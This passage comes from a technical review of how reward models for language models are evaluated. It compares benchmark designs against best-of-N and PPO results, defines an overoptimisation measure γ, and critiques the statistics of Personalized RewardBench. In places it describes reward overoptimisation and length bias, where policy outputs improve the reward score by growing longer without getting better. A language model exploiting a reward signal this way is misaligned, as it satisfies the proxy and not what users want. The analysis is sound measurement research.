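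Kim and colleagues evaluated the same 14 reward models on 500 mathematics problems using 16 test designs, then compared the results with how the models performed in best-of-64 sampling and PPO. In mathematics, a response is right or wrong, so differences in taste cannot explain a poor match between test results and performance in use.

The first design in the table follows the original RewardBench and pairs a correct solution by a person with a wrong one by an early version of GPT-4. The second has three correct and three wrong solutions from various language models, and a reward model passes only if it scores every correct solution higher than every wrong one. Random scoring would pass 50% of the time in the first design and 5% in the second. The last two columns show the share of problems that the language model MetaMATH-Mistral-7B solved with each reward model's help.

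| Reward model | RewardBench design | Three against three | Best-of-64 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4B | 95.1% | 8.1% | 26.2% | 26.0% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 98.7% | 18.6% | 37.8% | 27.2% |
| InternLM2, 7B | 94.9% | 31.3% | 46.0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 66.4% | 34.1% | 52.8% | 30.2% |
| Skywork-o1, 7B | 79.9% | 39.4% | 56.2% | 29.4% |

The OpenAssistant model scored very well on the first design but was the worst of the 14 models in best-of-64. Length probably explains its high score. The correct solutions, written by people, averaged 219 tokens, and the wrong ones were much longer. When GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions step by step, their average length rose to 407 tokens and the OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 20.2%.

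To summarise overoptimisation in one number, Kim and colleagues draw two curves of true quality as KL increases. In *f*, a perfect or near-perfect judge selects the responses, and in *g*, the reward model under test does:

γ = area between *f* and *g* / area under *f*

A γ of 0 means the reward model selects as well as the judge. With correctness as the standard, the RewardBench design explained only 3% of the variation in γ between reward models, while the three-against-three design explained 94%. Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scored responses per reward model, so a small test that predicts it would save a lot of computation.

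γ and best-of-64 results both come from selecting responses to the same problems, which makes their close relation less informative. PPO is a more independent check, and γ explained over 70% of the variation there. But the PPO results in the table span only about 4 points, and each has a standard error of about 2 points. The design that matched γ best explained 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another design explained over 83%. Kim and colleagues warn against building a benchmark only to match γ, although with so few reward models the difference between the two designs may be due to chance.

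They advise using several right and wrong responses per prompt, taking them from many language models, and avoiding large differences in length. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* supports the first recommendation. With a fixed budget, adding responses to each prompt improved the test more than adding prompts.

### The evidence for personalised models

Predicting individual users' choices more accurately would be most valuable if it led to responses that those users like better. *Personalized RewardBench* includes an experiment on this question and concludes that its accuracy scores faithfully predict performance in use. The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion, and all six reward models in it were general ones that used no information about the user.

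The researchers used each reward model for best-of-16 sampling and PPO with a language model of only half a billion parameters. A larger language model then judged how well the responses covered what each user wanted. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. The corresponding correlations for the two datasets in Ryan and colleagues' benchmark were between 0.03 and 0.14.

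With six models, these differences mean very little. A random ranking would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The paper's narrow margins of error for each model's accuracy do not make up for the small number of models. The paper also reports a score of 0.92 or more on NDCG, a measure that gives extra weight to the top of a ranking. About two-thirds of the maximum NDCG score comes from putting the right model first, which the benchmark did. But one reward model came second in both uses, and the benchmark ranked it last.

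The PPO runs seem to have been unstable. The untrained model averaged 0.14 on the judge's scale from 0 to 1. After PPO, two of the six versions scored below 0.10, while the best reached 0.33. One version scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on questions about society. The researchers had set β to zero, so no penalty kept the language model from drifting away from its starting point. The ranking may therefore partly reflect which runs happened to go wrong.

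A better experiment would train a pooled and a personalised reward model from the same backbone on the same pairs, use both to select from the same candidate responses, and ask the users which selections they prefer. The PReF experiment with volunteers came close but had no pooled model.

### Confounds in downstream tests

Kim and colleagues note an objection to making the trained language model the final test of a reward model. The result depends on many ad hoc choices, including the training algorithm, its settings and the amount of computation. A reward model can win this test because those choices suit it, just as it can win on a benchmark because of leaked data.

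*EnGRICH* (2026) avoids several of these problems. Every run uses the same prompts, starting model, settings and number of generated responses, and the final evaluators are independent of the reward models. The reward models compare responses in a double-elimination tournament, and each response's rank determines its reward. Using ranks removes differences in score scale, so one reward model cannot win just because its scores suit the chosen β, but it also removes any real advantage from a better spread of scores. Researchers who use raw scores should tune β separately for each reward model, with the same number of trials.

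The judge can bring back the biases that researchers tried to remove from the test pairs. If the reward model and the judge both favour long responses, training will appear to succeed when the responses have only become longer. *Personalized RewardBench* reports that its judge agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. However, each pair contrasts a response written to cover the user's wishes with one written to avoid them, and such pairs are much easier to judge than two similar attempts by a small language model. In Kim and colleagues' safety tests, where an LLM judged the outcome, scores from their own test design no longer had a significant linear relation with best-of-N results, and they attribute this to the judge's instability.

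The choice of checkpoint matters because of overoptimisation. Suppose one language model peaks at 61 during training and then falls to 52, while another rises to 60 and stays there. The first looks better only if researchers report each model's best checkpoint rather than its last. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several settings for each reward model, which may hide such declines and make decent reward models look more alike. A developer can stop at the peak only by measuring quality independently of the reward model, whose score may still be rising. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends checking the final system with new human judgments and adversarial prompts. Researchers should also plot quality against KL for the whole run, so readers can see where each reward model stops helping.
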